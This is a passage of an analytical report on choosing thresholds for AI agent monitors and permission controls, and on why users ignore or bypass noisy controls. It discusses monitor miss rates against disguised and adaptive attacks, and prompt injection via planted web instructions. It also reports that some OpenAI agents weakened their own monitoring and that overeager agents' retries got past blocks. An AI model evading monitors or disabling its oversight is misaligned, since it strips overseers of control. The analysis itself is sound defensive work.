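A second stage can also shift the frontier. Neither of Anthropic's two operating points dominates the other, but they can still lie on different curves. Suppose a team wanted a false positive rate of 0.4% and had only the first stage at its published setting. The team could apply that stage to a random 4.7% of actions and allow the rest, which would catch 4.4% of the harmful ones. The full pipeline catches 83% at that rate. A looser first stage would do better than random selection, but Anthropic gives no figures for one, so the size of the second stage's contribution is unknown.

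Kramár and colleagues tested a two-stage design in which a probe that needs little computation decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model. When the probe passed on about 8% of prompts, the combination had a lower weighted error than either the probe or the language model alone. They also report that such a combination can outperform the language model alone with roughly a fiftieth of the computation. The error bars overlap widely, so the evidence is stronger for the saving in computation than for the gain in accuracy.

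Even a poor second detector can help. Ulvila and Gaffney combined the detector in the table above with a weaker one that it dominated. If the operator responds to an alarm from either, an intrusion gets through only when both miss it. At setting 5 the stronger detector misses 28% of intrusions. If the weaker one misses half and their errors are independent, the combination misses 0.28 × 0.50, or 14%. The false positive rate rises from 15 to 75 per 100,000, but at R = 500 the expected cost still falls from 0.009 to about 0.005. This gain depends largely on the errors being independent. Two AI monitors built on similar models may well miss the same actions, and the second would then add false alarms but catch little that the first missed.

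Giving a monitor more context can improve or worsen the frontier. When Anthropic let its monitor read the agent's own messages and the output of its tools, the monitor performed worse on the overeager actions. Anthropic suspects this is partly because a shorter record is easier to read. A version that saw only the agent's commands had the fewest misses, but it also blocked actions that users had clearly requested, so it was stricter but not necessarily better.

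When Anthropic strengthened the monitor in 2026, also mainly by giving it more context, its miss rate on Apollo Research's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Without a matching false positive rate, this drop doesn't show whether the frontier shifted or the monitor only moved along it.

The new version's results on the attacks that Apollo had withheld suggest that more than the threshold changed. It caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught. Lowering a threshold on unchanged scores can only add catches. Unless the lost catches were random variation between runs, the new monitor must have scored some attacks differently, though not necessarily more accurately.

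Whether the change was worthwhile could depend on the missing false positive rate. Suppose the five-point improvement carried over to real harmful actions, which Anthropic warns against assuming. If one action in 10,000 were harmful and R were 1,000, the improvement would justify raising the false positive rate by up to 0.5 points, from 0.4% to 0.9%. If R were 100, the limit would be 0.05 points.

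### Choosing by a cap

Many teams cap one type of error, for example by letting the control block at most 1% of benign actions, and then catch as much harm as they can within that limit. *Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review of classification methods, calls this the Neyman-Pearson approach and contrasts it with minimising a cost-weighted sum of the two errors. The main appeal of a cap is that teams don't have to quantify the harm each error does. *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) gives the example of medical tests, whose errors cause anxiety and pain that are hard to measure.

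But a cap on false alarms still implies a judgment about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. Suppose the operator of Ulvila and Gaffney's detector allows at most 10 false alarms per 100,000 benign sessions. The cap rules out setting 5, and the best setting it allows is setting 4, which the table shows is right only if R is between 23 and 38. The cap is therefore inconsistent with a belief that a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm. Under that belief, the roughly 1.3 additional intrusions that setting 5 would catch in a million sessions would justify about 650 more false alarms, and setting 5 would add only 50.

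The cost ratio implied by the cap also changes with the rate of intrusions, even if the cap stays the same. If intrusions became ten times rarer, the same cap would imply a ratio between about 230 and 380. If the operator fixed R instead, they would loosen the control as harm became rarer, because accepting each false alarm would prevent less harm.

A cap can also make a control too strict. An operator with R = 10 should choose setting 2, but an operator told to catch as much as possible within the cap will choose setting 4, which uses the whole allowance and adds catches that are not worth the extra false alarms.

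Caps make more sense when they reflect a real limit. If a security team can investigate only 200 alarms a day, further alarms will go unread however much a miss costs. The implied price then indicates the value of more capacity. If it is far below the R that the team believes in, the team should hire another analyst. *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon, 2006) accounts for overload through the cost of a false alarm instead of a cap. Operators who cannot keep up with the alarms raise that cost, which moves the detector to a setting that raises fewer alarms. If they have to keep raising it, the lowest-cost option is eventually to run no detector, and they then need either more staff or a better detector.

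A cap often falls between two available settings. Provost and Fawcett show that the control can apply one or the other at random to each action, in the proportion that meets the cap exactly. With a cap of 12.5 per 100,000, Ulvila and Gaffney's detector could use settings 4 and 5 half the time each and catch 71% of intrusions. Choosing by price doesn't require mixing, because one of the two settings always costs no more than the mixture.

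### Making a cap hold

A threshold that meets a cap on test data may exceed it in use, since the test set might have contained unusually easy cases. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* describes a way to allow for this. Its monitor receives a safety score after each step of a model's output and raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. The threshold comes from a set of labelled outputs. If the set contains n safe outputs and a candidate threshold gives false alarms on k of them, the threshold is acceptable when:

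(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ cap

The procedure then takes the strictest acceptable threshold. With 100 safe outputs and a cap of 5%, it allows at most four false alarms. This keeps the false alarm rate within the cap on average over many possible test sets. A second, more cautious version keeps the rate within the cap for all but a small, chosen share of test sets, so it usually catches fewer unsafe outputs.

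The researchers tried both versions on mathematics problems and on two sets of harmful conversations. False alarms always stayed within the caps, in the sense that each version guarantees. The monitors caught nearly all the harmful outputs in one set of conversations, where the scores came from a model trained for that task, but less than 80% in the other, where the scores came from the general-purpose safety model Llama Guard. The single threshold did about as well as more elaborate statistical tests, which caught more of the wrong mathematics solutions in some settings but raised the alarm later. The threshold caught wrong solutions about halfway through, early enough to stop some of the faulty output.

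The same procedure can cap misses instead, but this leaves the false alarm rate uncontrolled. On the mathematics problems, a low cap on misses led to many false alarms. A team can guarantee a limit on one of the two rates by moving along the frontier, but it needs a better score to improve both.

Under a strict cap on false alarms, a monitor may catch nothing. *PrefixGuard* (2026), which predicts when an agent is about to fail at its task, set a 10% cap in 48 test runs of its monitor. In 25 of them, the monitor never raised an alarm. It sorted situations into a few risk levels, and successful agents reached the highest level so often that raising alarms only at that level would have exceeded the cap. Because a monitor can stay within its cap while offering no protection, a report that it does so means little unless the report also gives the monitor's recall.

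The guarantee also assumes that future cases resemble the labelled ones. This assumption can fail badly even when nobody is trying to defeat the monitor. Rates that Gao capped at 10% reached nearly 20% on new tasks.

### Adversaries who adapt

A measured frontier shows how a control performs against a fixed set of harmful actions, but an attacker can respond to the control. For this reason, Cárdenas and Baras (2006) argue in *Evaluation of Classifiers* that average performance is the wrong goal in security, and recommend judging a detector by its performance against the worst attack an adversary could feasibly mount.

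Kramár and colleagues' results suggest how large the difference can be. At the same threshold, their chosen probe missed 8.6% of short attack prompts and 42.5% of prompts in which another model had disguised the request. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the monitor, the miss rate rose from 8.6% to 20.7%. The false positive rate on ordinary prompts did not change, so the true operating point was well below the measured one. The disguises were fairly simple, and each request was disguised only once. An attacker who could see the monitor's verdicts and try again might do better. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

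Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon show how to draw a more cautious frontier. They assume that an attacker can make a share β of attacks undetectable and can make a share α of harmless events set off alarms. Each point on the frontier then becomes:

- recall × (1 − β)
- α + false positive rate × (1 − α)

With β at 20% and α at 0.1%, recall at setting 5 of Ulvila and Gaffney's detector falls from 72% to 58%, and false alarms rise from 15 to 115 per 100,000. At R = 500, the expected cost rises by about 60%, to 0.015. The team should then choose the setting with the lowest expected cost on this worse frontier. Cárdenas and colleagues admit that α and β are not easy to estimate.

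Attackers can also change the base rate by attacking more or less often, so a setting that was best at the old rate may be poor at the new one. Cárdenas and Baras give an example in which misses and false alarms have equal costs, and a detector flags 75% of attacks and 50% of normal events. An operator who investigates every alarm is wrong half the time when there are no attacks, and one who ignores every alarm is always wrong when every event is an attack. An operator who investigates a random four fifths of the alarms misses 40% of attacks and needlessly investigates 40% of normal events, so the expected error rate is 40% whatever the attacker does.

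Adaptation by attackers can also make a strict threshold more valuable than the measured frontier suggests. *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* (2019) points out that a strict detector forces attackers to weaken their attacks to stay hidden, while a loose one leaves room for more damaging attacks. The damage from a missed attack therefore depends on the threshold. Suppose a missed attack does as much harm as 1,000 false positives at a loose setting and 200 at a strict one. A team that treated this harm as fixed would count the extra attacks caught at the strict setting but overlook the reduced damage from those that still get through. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) avoids this error by assuming that the attacker knows the threshold. It finds the attacker's most damaging response to each possible threshold, then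 chooses the threshold with the lowest total loss.

How much a team should discount its measured frontier depends on the source of the harm. Someone who plants instructions in a web page may have tested them against the same monitor beforehand. An overeager agent that deletes the wrong branch isn't trying to evade the monitor, although its retries after a block can get past it by accident. A team that faces both should measure a separate frontier for each, since a single curve from mixed test cases would understate safety against the agent's mistakes and overstate it against attacks.

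## Why people ignore, bypass or switch off noisy controls

A control's recall matters only while the control is running and people act on its warnings. Many people approve whatever an agent asks, write rules that skip the check, or switch it off. False positives make these responses more likely, so a stricter setting can stop less harm than a looser one.

### Compliance and reliance

Research on alarms distinguishes two kinds of trust. Compliance means acting on an alarm when it sounds, as when a user takes a warning about a command seriously. Reliance means getting on with other work while the alarm is silent, as when a user leaves the agent unwatched because the control has raised no warning.

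In theory, false alarms make people less likely to act on an alarm (compliance), while misses make them less likely to trust its silence (reliance). Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this with 32 students in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. Each student used a joystick to steady a drifting target while watching a gauge, and pressed a key when the gauge left its safe range. This happened in 40 of 80 half-minute trials, and reading the gauge took mental arithmetic. One group had no alarm, and the other three had spoken alarms of differing quality. The students knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

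| Alarm | Its errors in 80 trials | Detection score | Equivalent error rate | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.03 | 6% | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 0 | 3.20 | 5% | 0.42 s |
| Miss-prone | 32 misses | 2.61 | 10% | 0.88 s |
| False-alarm-prone | 32 false alarms | 2.04 | 15% | 1.91 s |

The detection score, d′, measures how well the student and the alarm together told failures from normal readings. It is the z-score of the student's hit rate minus the z-score of their false alarm rate. The fourth column converts d′ into the error rate of someone whose miss rate and false alarm rate are equal.

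Both imperfect alarms were wrong in 40% of trials, but the one that gave false alarms hurt performance more. Students who had it did worse than students with no alarm. The false alarms also reduced compliance. Students still responded to 93% of the correct alarms, but took 1.69 seconds, compared with 0.41 seconds with the perfect alarm, probably because they checked the gauge first.

Students whose alarm gave false alarms also relied less on its silence, which the theory did not predict. It never missed a failure, so they could have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. But their joystick control suffered even before any alarm had sounded, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. Misses reduced only this reliance on silence. When the miss-prone alarm sounded, students responded as fast as those with the perfect one.

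Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms interrupt people more often and are easier to notice than misses, so they may damage trust in the whole system. The analysis included seven or eight students per group, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. The alarm prone to false alarms also sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, so students had few chances to learn that its silence was reliable.

A larger experiment avoided some of these problems. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, asked 60 students to find a digit in blurred images, with a red or green cue before each image and feedback after each answer. When 95% of the red cues were correct, students relied on the green ones. When only 75% of the red cues were correct, students ignored the green cues, although 90% of those were still correct. Making the green cues less accurate had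 no measurable effect on compliance with the red ones. Because the feedback made both kinds of error equally visible, Wiczorek and colleagues doubt that visibility alone explains the difference. People may be more afraid of causing a miss, and so stop relying on a system after any kind of error.

False alarms don't always hurt performance on people's other tasks. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots complied less with a traffic alert as it became more prone to false alarms, but did better at the flight-control task they were performing at the same time. Ignoring a poor alarm can free attention for other work, but it also makes people more likely to miss the problems the alarm was meant to catch.

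### Why air traffic controllers did not ignore true alerts

Evidence from a real workplace is more reassuring. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 alerts warning controllers that two aircraft might come too close. About 45% were false, close to the 44% in Dixon's false-alarm-prone group. Centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that controllers there neglected true alerts or responded to them more slowly. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared.

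That last finding may explain much of the difference. Controllers watch the traffic themselves, so the alert is a second check on what they can already see. Dixon's students had to neglect the joystick and do arithmetic to judge an alarm. Even the controllers complied less often when a conflict was hard to visualise.

The number of alarms may matter as well as the share that are false. Dixon's students heard 72 alarms in 40 minutes, or one every 33 seconds. In Song and Wolfe (2026), *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, drivers watched videos of real roads and reported hazards. Warnings that missed a fifth of the hazards but never gave a false alarm sped up their responses. In a second experiment, which included false alarms, the warnings brought no benefit, whether they were right in 80% of trials or 50%. Song and Wolfe note that some earlier studies found similar compliance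 at different false alarm rates, but those studies had eight or fewer false alarms per session, while theirs had at least 20. Their drivers also found 93% of the hazards and needed little help, so a harder task might have shown some benefit.

The air traffic study also has limits. It compared centres that may have differed in other ways, and it included only about 270 true alerts, so a small increase in neglect would have been hard to detect. It also didn't cover extreme cases. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) describes a West African system in which experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts to be false.

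Controllers who don't respond to an alert also haven't necessarily neglected it. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers did not respond to most alerts, many of which were very brief. Taking into account the length of alerts and controllers' responses, *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts at en route centres were nuisances. The 45% figure therefore depends partly on what counts as false.

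Permission prompts for coding agents resemble Dixon's experiment more than air traffic control. They can arrive dozens of times a day, while the user is busy with something else. If one prompt in 1,000 concerns a harmful command, 99.9% are false alarms. Checking a prompt can also be hard, because a command's effect may not be clear from its text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the file.

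### How often people catch a dangerous command

Anthropic's August 2026 study with 1,053 paid testers measured how people respond to such prompts. The testers caught 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands, against 89% for auto mode. Their catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's stayed flat. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for, and approving a planted command did no damage because only the text of the prompt had changed.

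The published counts also show how far the two sets of catches overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught only six (5%) of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. If people had reviewed everything auto mode allowed and done no better than the testers, the combined catch rate would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

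Fatigue explains only part of the result, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The decline may not all be due to fatigue either. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the position of the planted prompt, and if it did not, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest from the start.

The study probably exaggerates how careless developers are with their own work. The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them. Each session had only one planted command, so the study could not show whether people become more careful after a scare. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, and only on clearly dangerous commands. It reported no false positive rate for the comparison, in which a control that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

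People can do much better under other conditions. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked. One group approved each action separately, a second had an AI model review the actions, and a third set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

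The group that approved each action blocked about 60% of the overreach, several times the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught. It had only 18 decisions to make, all about everyday matters such as email and purchases. All participants had also judged examples of each kind of consequence beforehand, which may have made them more alert.

Standing rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to 10.9 but blocked only about 40% of the overreach. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. Participants in this group approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead. Showing people fewer prompts therefore does not guarantee that they will answer the remaining ones well.

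The choice of which prompts to remove also matters. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated users who become more likely to approve with every prompt. When the control asked only about payment amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31% of attacked sessions, mostly through actions that no longer triggered a prompt.

Turan simulated the opposite mistake, asking too often. The model assumes a reviewer who catches everything for the first C reviews and then gets worse. After ℓ reviews, the chance of catching a dangerous action is:

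max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With C = 25, sending all 125 test actions to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64% reduced that to 42%, because the reviewer was less tired when dangerous actions arrived. The best share to send depends entirely on the assumed curve, which no one has fitted to real reviewers of agent actions. Anthropic's study gives two rough points on the curve, 17% and 5%, both far below what Turan assumes.

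### How users loosen controls

Many users avoid the prompts altogether. Anthropic published figures on Claude Code users in August 2026, with the settings data dating from June:

| Behaviour | Share |
|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approve | 97% |
| Active command-line users who have written a rule allowing some shell commands | 49.5% |
| Users who have used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% |
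| Interactive sessions that start in bypass mode | 25% |

The study with paid testers is much better evidence of careless approval than the 97% approval rate. That rate does not by itself show that people have stopped reading, because nearly all prompts are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve even more of them. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they read some requests, but people reject plans for many reasons besides danger.

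The 62% combines use of "don't ask again" with use of bypass mode. Clicking "don't ask again" for the command that runs a project's tests removes a repeated false positive at little risk, whereas bypass mode lets the agent run without any permission checks. The 25% of sessions that start in bypass mode is therefore the clearest sign of people switching the control off, although some of those sessions may run on isolated machines with little to damage.

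Some users have worryingly broad shell rules. Anthropic says that 5% have a rule allowing any shell command and another 43% have one allowing every command that starts an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who have written a rule. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

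OpenAI found the same habits among Codex users. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex's restrictions led some users to switch to Full Access mode, which enforces no sandbox. Others approved commands they did not understand, and a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with `python`. One configuration file always allowed a command that started a second copy of Codex with its checks turned off.

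These habits contribute to real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt told the user too little to make an informed choice. The reports show how the failures happen but not how often, because people seldom report sessions where bypassing the control did no harm.

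*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) places much of the blame on product design. In the commercial agents it examined, the only alternative to frequent prompts was often an AI reviewer that users could barely adjust.

### Precision first in code review

OpenAI responded to the same problem in another product by deliberately accepting more misses. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe an AI reviewer that comments on possible bugs in proposed code changes. They argue that users will bypass a noisy system, so they put precision first and accepted modestly lower recall. The reviewer should post a comment only if its expected value is positive:

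P × S − V − (1 − P) × F > 0, or P > (V + F) / (S + F)

P is the probability that the comment is correct, S is the time a correct comment saves, V is the time it takes to check any comment, and F is the further loss from a false alarm. Suppose a real bug would waste 60 minutes, checking a comment takes five, and a false alarm wastes another five by breaking the developer's concentration. The reviewer should then comment if it is at least 15% sure. If each false alarm also makes the developer less likely to read later comments, and that loss is equivalent to another 25 minutes, the threshold rises to 39%. If a typo would waste only two minutes, a comment on it is not worth posting even if it is certainly correct, because checking it takes five.

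Developers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This suggests that most comments were worth reading, but it doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed. OpenAI makes the opposite choice when it uses automated checks to train models, tolerating many false alarms to catch more mistakes. Developers don't have to read those alarms, so the false ones won't lead them to start ignoring the checks.

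The argument for precision applies only partly to controls that block actions. If an AI reviewer misses a bug, tests or a human reviewer may still catch it, but they may be unable to undo a leak or deletion that a control failed to block.

### Why operators may switch off a useful control

An operator feels each false positive immediately. Misses are rare, may take months to come to light, and often hurt someone else. Correct blocks are also rare, and they are easy to overlook because the damage they prevent never happens.

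Suppose a developer's agent makes 100 checked actions a day and one action in 10,000 is harmful. Over 100 working days, the first stage of Claude Code's monitor, used alone, would wrongly block about 850 actions and have a 93% chance of catching the one harmful action. The full pipeline would wrongly block about 40 and have an 83% chance of catching it. Either way, the developer would see many false alarms and at most one real one.

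Switching the control off can be sensible for an operator who bears only part of the harm from a miss. Suppose a miss does as much harm to the operator as 500 false positives, but as much harm to everyone combined as 10,000 false positives. The table shows the expected harm from 10,000 checked actions, measured in false positives.

| Setting | Cost to the operator | Cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|
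| No control | 500 | 10,000 |
| Full pipeline | 125 | 1,740 |
| First stage alone | 883 | 1,510 |

The first stage alone has the lowest cost to everyone, but it leaves the operator worse off than having no control. If the operator is free to choose, installing only that stage is likely to lead to the worst outcome in the last column. The full pipeline costs everyone slightly more than the first stage would if it stayed on, but the operator has a reason to keep the full pipeline.

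Operators may also misjudge how much they could lose by bypassing a control. Someone who has bypassed it for a year without an incident may conclude that it was unnecessary. But with 25,000 actions a year and one in 100,000 harmful, there would be about a 78% chance of a year with no harmful action, even if one such action could destroy the company's records.

### Effective recall

To account for people who switch a control off, a team can multiply its recall by the share of actions it still checks:

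effective recall = recall × share of actions still checked

Suppose users switch off the stricter of the same two Claude Code monitor settings for 40% of actions and the quieter one for 5%. Anthropic has not published switch-off rates for either setting.

| Setting | Recall | Switched off (assumed) | Effective recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 93.4% | 40% | 56% |
| Full pipeline | 83% | 5% | 79% |

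The quieter setting stops far more harm in this example. The two settings would stop the same amount if users switched off the stricter one for only 15.6% of actions, since 0.934 × 0.844 is also 79%. If nobody switched off the quieter setting, the break-even would be 11.1%. The difference in recall is based on only 52 test cases, so the true break-even could plausibly be anywhere between 7% and 16%.

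Which setting is better depends on how strongly false positives drive people away. If each additional percentage point of false positive rate leads users to stop checking another 1.4% of actions, the two settings have about the same effective recall. If users are more sensitive than that, the quieter setting has higher effective recall.

Effective recall leaves out the cost of false positives. If users switch off the quieter setting for 5% of actions, the stricter setting is worse once they switch it off for more than 7.6%, based on the costs to everyone in the previous example. A team that compared only effective recall would tolerate twice that share.

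The formula also assumes that harm is as common among unchecked actions as among checked ones. If the 40% of actions that skip the stricter check include 60% of the harmful ones, the check's effective recall is 37%. If they include only 10%, it is 84%. Both are plausible, because developers may switch the control off where it interrupts them most, which could be where the work is risky, or only for throwaway projects. Some also leave auto mode to check risky work by hand, as Kunsman does at Gusto. Those actions still get checked, but recall then depends on how carefully the developer reads them.

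### Remedies and their drawbacks

Quieter defaults reduce interruptions even for people who never open the settings. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. But a sandbox protects only what its configuration covers, and a quieter monitor gives worse protection to users who would have tolerated a stricter one.

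Quiet controls can also encourage overreliance. OpenAI warns that teams may start to treat a code review that finds no problems as a guarantee. If users stop checking an agent's work because the monitor rarely flags anything, they will no longer catch what it misses.

Making the check free removes another reason to skip it. Anthropic no longer charges Claude Code users on several plans for the computing that auto mode's monitor uses. This helps people who were avoiding the charge, but it does not reduce interruptions. It also moves the cost to the provider, which has more reason to choose a cheaper monitor or check fewer actions.

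Administrators can take the decision away from individual users. Anthropic lets them fix the default mode for a whole organisation, and Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Auto mode ignores broad allow-rules, such as one covering every Python command, but they apply again when the user switches modes. Locking a control on makes most sense when outsiders would bear much of the harm, because users then have too little reason to keep it on themselves.

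If people cannot switch off a noisy control, they may work around it by copying the agent's command and running it themselves, or by using an agent the company does not manage, where no control logs what happens. The company also loses a useful warning, since users can no longer show that a control is too noisy by switching it off. A ban on bypassing can still lead to a better control. Vorwerck reports that at Nuro, which considered skipping permissions too dangerous, Zhou built a tool that automatically approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. Zhou dropped it when auto mode arrived.

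Locks need to work against the agent as well as its users, because OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

When exceptions expire, one impatient approval doesn't permanently weaken a control. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* warns that "always allow" choices silently widen what the agent may do. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. An exception could last for one session or one week, but shorter exceptions mean more prompts. One that expires daily adds a prompt a day, which is tolerable for one command but perhaps not for 30, and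 users may renew them all without reading. Narrow exceptions for harmless commands can safely last longer than broad ones.

A company can let users override a control and log each override. OpenAI tracks how often users overrule Auto-review, which can reveal a rule that needs fixing. Magnussen told Vorwerck that Garner Health's usage data gave the company much more confidence in its rollout. But a log doesn't prevent anything by itself, and someone has to read it. If employees expect to be punished for overrides, they may run the commands by hand. Those cases won't be logged as overrides, so the control will look more accurate than it is.

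It may also help to show people when a control was right. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, had 80 students sort good products from faulty ones with an automated aid. When the aid was better at the task than the students, they relied on it too little. Telling them after each decision whether they had been right increased their reliance on the aid and the accuracy of student and aid together. Feedback did not stop students from following an aid that was worse than they were. Such feedback is harder to give for controls on AI agents because someone must first establish which blocks were correct. A monthly list of confirmed catches would be a start, but it would also need to include false positives to help people judge the control.

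### When "users will disable it" justifies a weaker setting

People can excuse almost any weakness in a control by arguing that users will disable a stricter one. Taken to its limit, this argument leads to a control that never blocks anything, which users have no reason to switch off but whose effective recall is zero. Companies that sell agents also have a commercial reason to accept the argument, because customers want fewer interruptions. The argument therefore needs evidence about the particular settings being compared.

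The evidence has to show that the switch-off rate exceeds the break-even. For the two Claude Code settings, this means the stricter one would lose at least 11% of the checks that the quieter one keeps. The 25% of sessions that start in bypass mode can't settle this, because Anthropic published that figure while users were still choosing between manual prompts and other modes. A person who bypasses a prompt for every command might keep a monitor that wrongly blocks one in 12.

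A team can measure the switch-off rate directly by randomly assigning groups of users to the two settings and comparing the share of actions that each control still checks. The trial should run for months, because Anthropic's figures show that allow-rules accumulate over time. The team should also record which kinds of work go unchecked, because a small share of actions may cause much of the harm.

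Even a high switch-off rate does not justify a weaker setting if an easier fix would keep people using the control. If most of the false blocks come from one over-broad rule, the team should narrow that rule before raising the threshold for everything. If only some groups switch the control off, the others can keep the stricter setting. If the agent runs on servers where the company can lock the control without pushing people to work elsewhere, the risk of users switching it off is no reason to weaken it.

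## How to elicit a cost ratio from stakeholders

The cost ratio R has to come from people, and elicitation is a structured way of getting them to reveal the ratio they hold. Once R is known, calculating a threshold from it takes seconds.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a cost ratio elicited for a control on AI agents. Turan treated allowing the most dangerous actions as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, but chose that number without input from others and acknowledges that a less extreme one would have changed the result. A few studies come close, but none asks people to weigh blocked work against missed harm, so their answers can't be turned into a ratio. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asks people how far they would trust an agent with everyday tasks and how risky each task seems. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) presents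 users with 20 decisions about what data an agent may see. In *When Should Users Check* (2025), 39 of 48 participants preferred confirming an agent's work at chosen points along the way to checking it only at the end.

Researchers in criminal justice, machine learning and medicine have tried several methods that a team could use. For each method, the table gives a question the team might ask a developer whose agent could leak customer data.

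| Method | Example question | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | How many times worse is a leak than a needless block? | People give a round number that they can't defend |
| Scenario survey | Here is what happened to one company. Which of these ratios would you choose? | Answers depend on the scenario and on people's skill with numbers |
| Pairs of error tables | Do you prefer 2 misses and 40 false blocks, or 5 misses and 10 false blocks? | It takes many questions, and small tables can't show rare harm |
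| Trade-off question | Would you accept 100 more false blocks to stop one more leak? | Some people refuse every trade |
| Risk question | How likely would a leak have to be before you wanted the upload blocked? | Tiny probabilities mean little to most people |

### Asking for the number

Philadelphia's probation and parole department supervised about 50,000 people and wanted to know which of them were likely to be charged with murder or attempted murder within two years, so that it could give them closer supervision and more services. Berk, Sherman and colleagues (2009), in *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees*, built the forecast and asked the department's officials how bad each kind of error would be. The officials thought missing a murderer would be very bad. False positives did not trouble them much, because the main loss would be the price of extra services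 that might be a good idea anyway. When the researchers pushed them for a number, they broadly agreed on a cost ratio of 10 to 1 between missed murderers and false positives.

This method is quick, and it makes clear who chose the number. But nobody checked during the conversation whether the officials meant 10 rather than 5 or 50. Berk and colleagues report that ratios from 7 to 12 changed the results too little for anyone to object, which is reassuring only if the true ratio lies in that range.

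The answer also depends on what people think will happen after a false positive. *The use of cost information when defining critical values* (Seed, 2009), a published critique of the forecast, describes a false positive as keeping someone in prison unnecessarily. The department had closer supervision in mind, which is far less harmful. Someone who thinks a missed murder is ten times as bad as needless imprisonment should choose a much higher ratio for needless supervision. Similarly, a developer will give a different ratio if a false block makes the agent retry than if it ends an overnight session.

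### Why a ratio of errors is not a ratio of costs

Seed's main objection is that the researchers used the 10 as a target for the number of errors, when the officials had meant it to describe how bad a miss was compared with a false positive. The researchers adjusted the forecasting method until it produced about ten false positives for every miss. In the data used to build the forecast, it made 1,764 false positives and 185 misses, a ratio of 9.5 to 1, which Berk and colleagues regarded as very close to the officials' target.

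In the test data, 345 of 33,190 people were later charged. The forecast flagged 147 of them and missed 198. It also flagged 2,193 people who were not charged. The table compares the costs of using the forecast and of flagging nobody, with the cost of one false positive as the unit.

| Policy | False positives | Misses | Total cost at R = 10 | Total cost at R = 15 | Total cost at R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
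| Use the forecast | 2,193 | 198 | 4,173 | 5,163 | 21,993 |
| Flag nobody | 0 | 345 | 3,450 | 5,175 | 34,500 |

At the officials' ratio, using the forecast was worse than having none. (Seed puts the cost of flagging nobody at 3,480, from a slightly different count of people charged.) The threshold rule leads to the same conclusion. At R = 10, the department should flag only people whose probability of being charged is at least 9.1%, but only 6.3% of the people it flagged were later charged. A stricter cut-off, which would have flagged fewer people at higher risk, could still have made the forecast useful at that ratio.

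The forecast breaks even at a cost ratio of about 15, and Seed suggests that the officials' stated ratio of 10 may have been too low. The officials thought false positives did little harm, and they were pleased with a forecast that made about 15 false positives for every murderer it identified, so they may have held a higher ratio than they stated.

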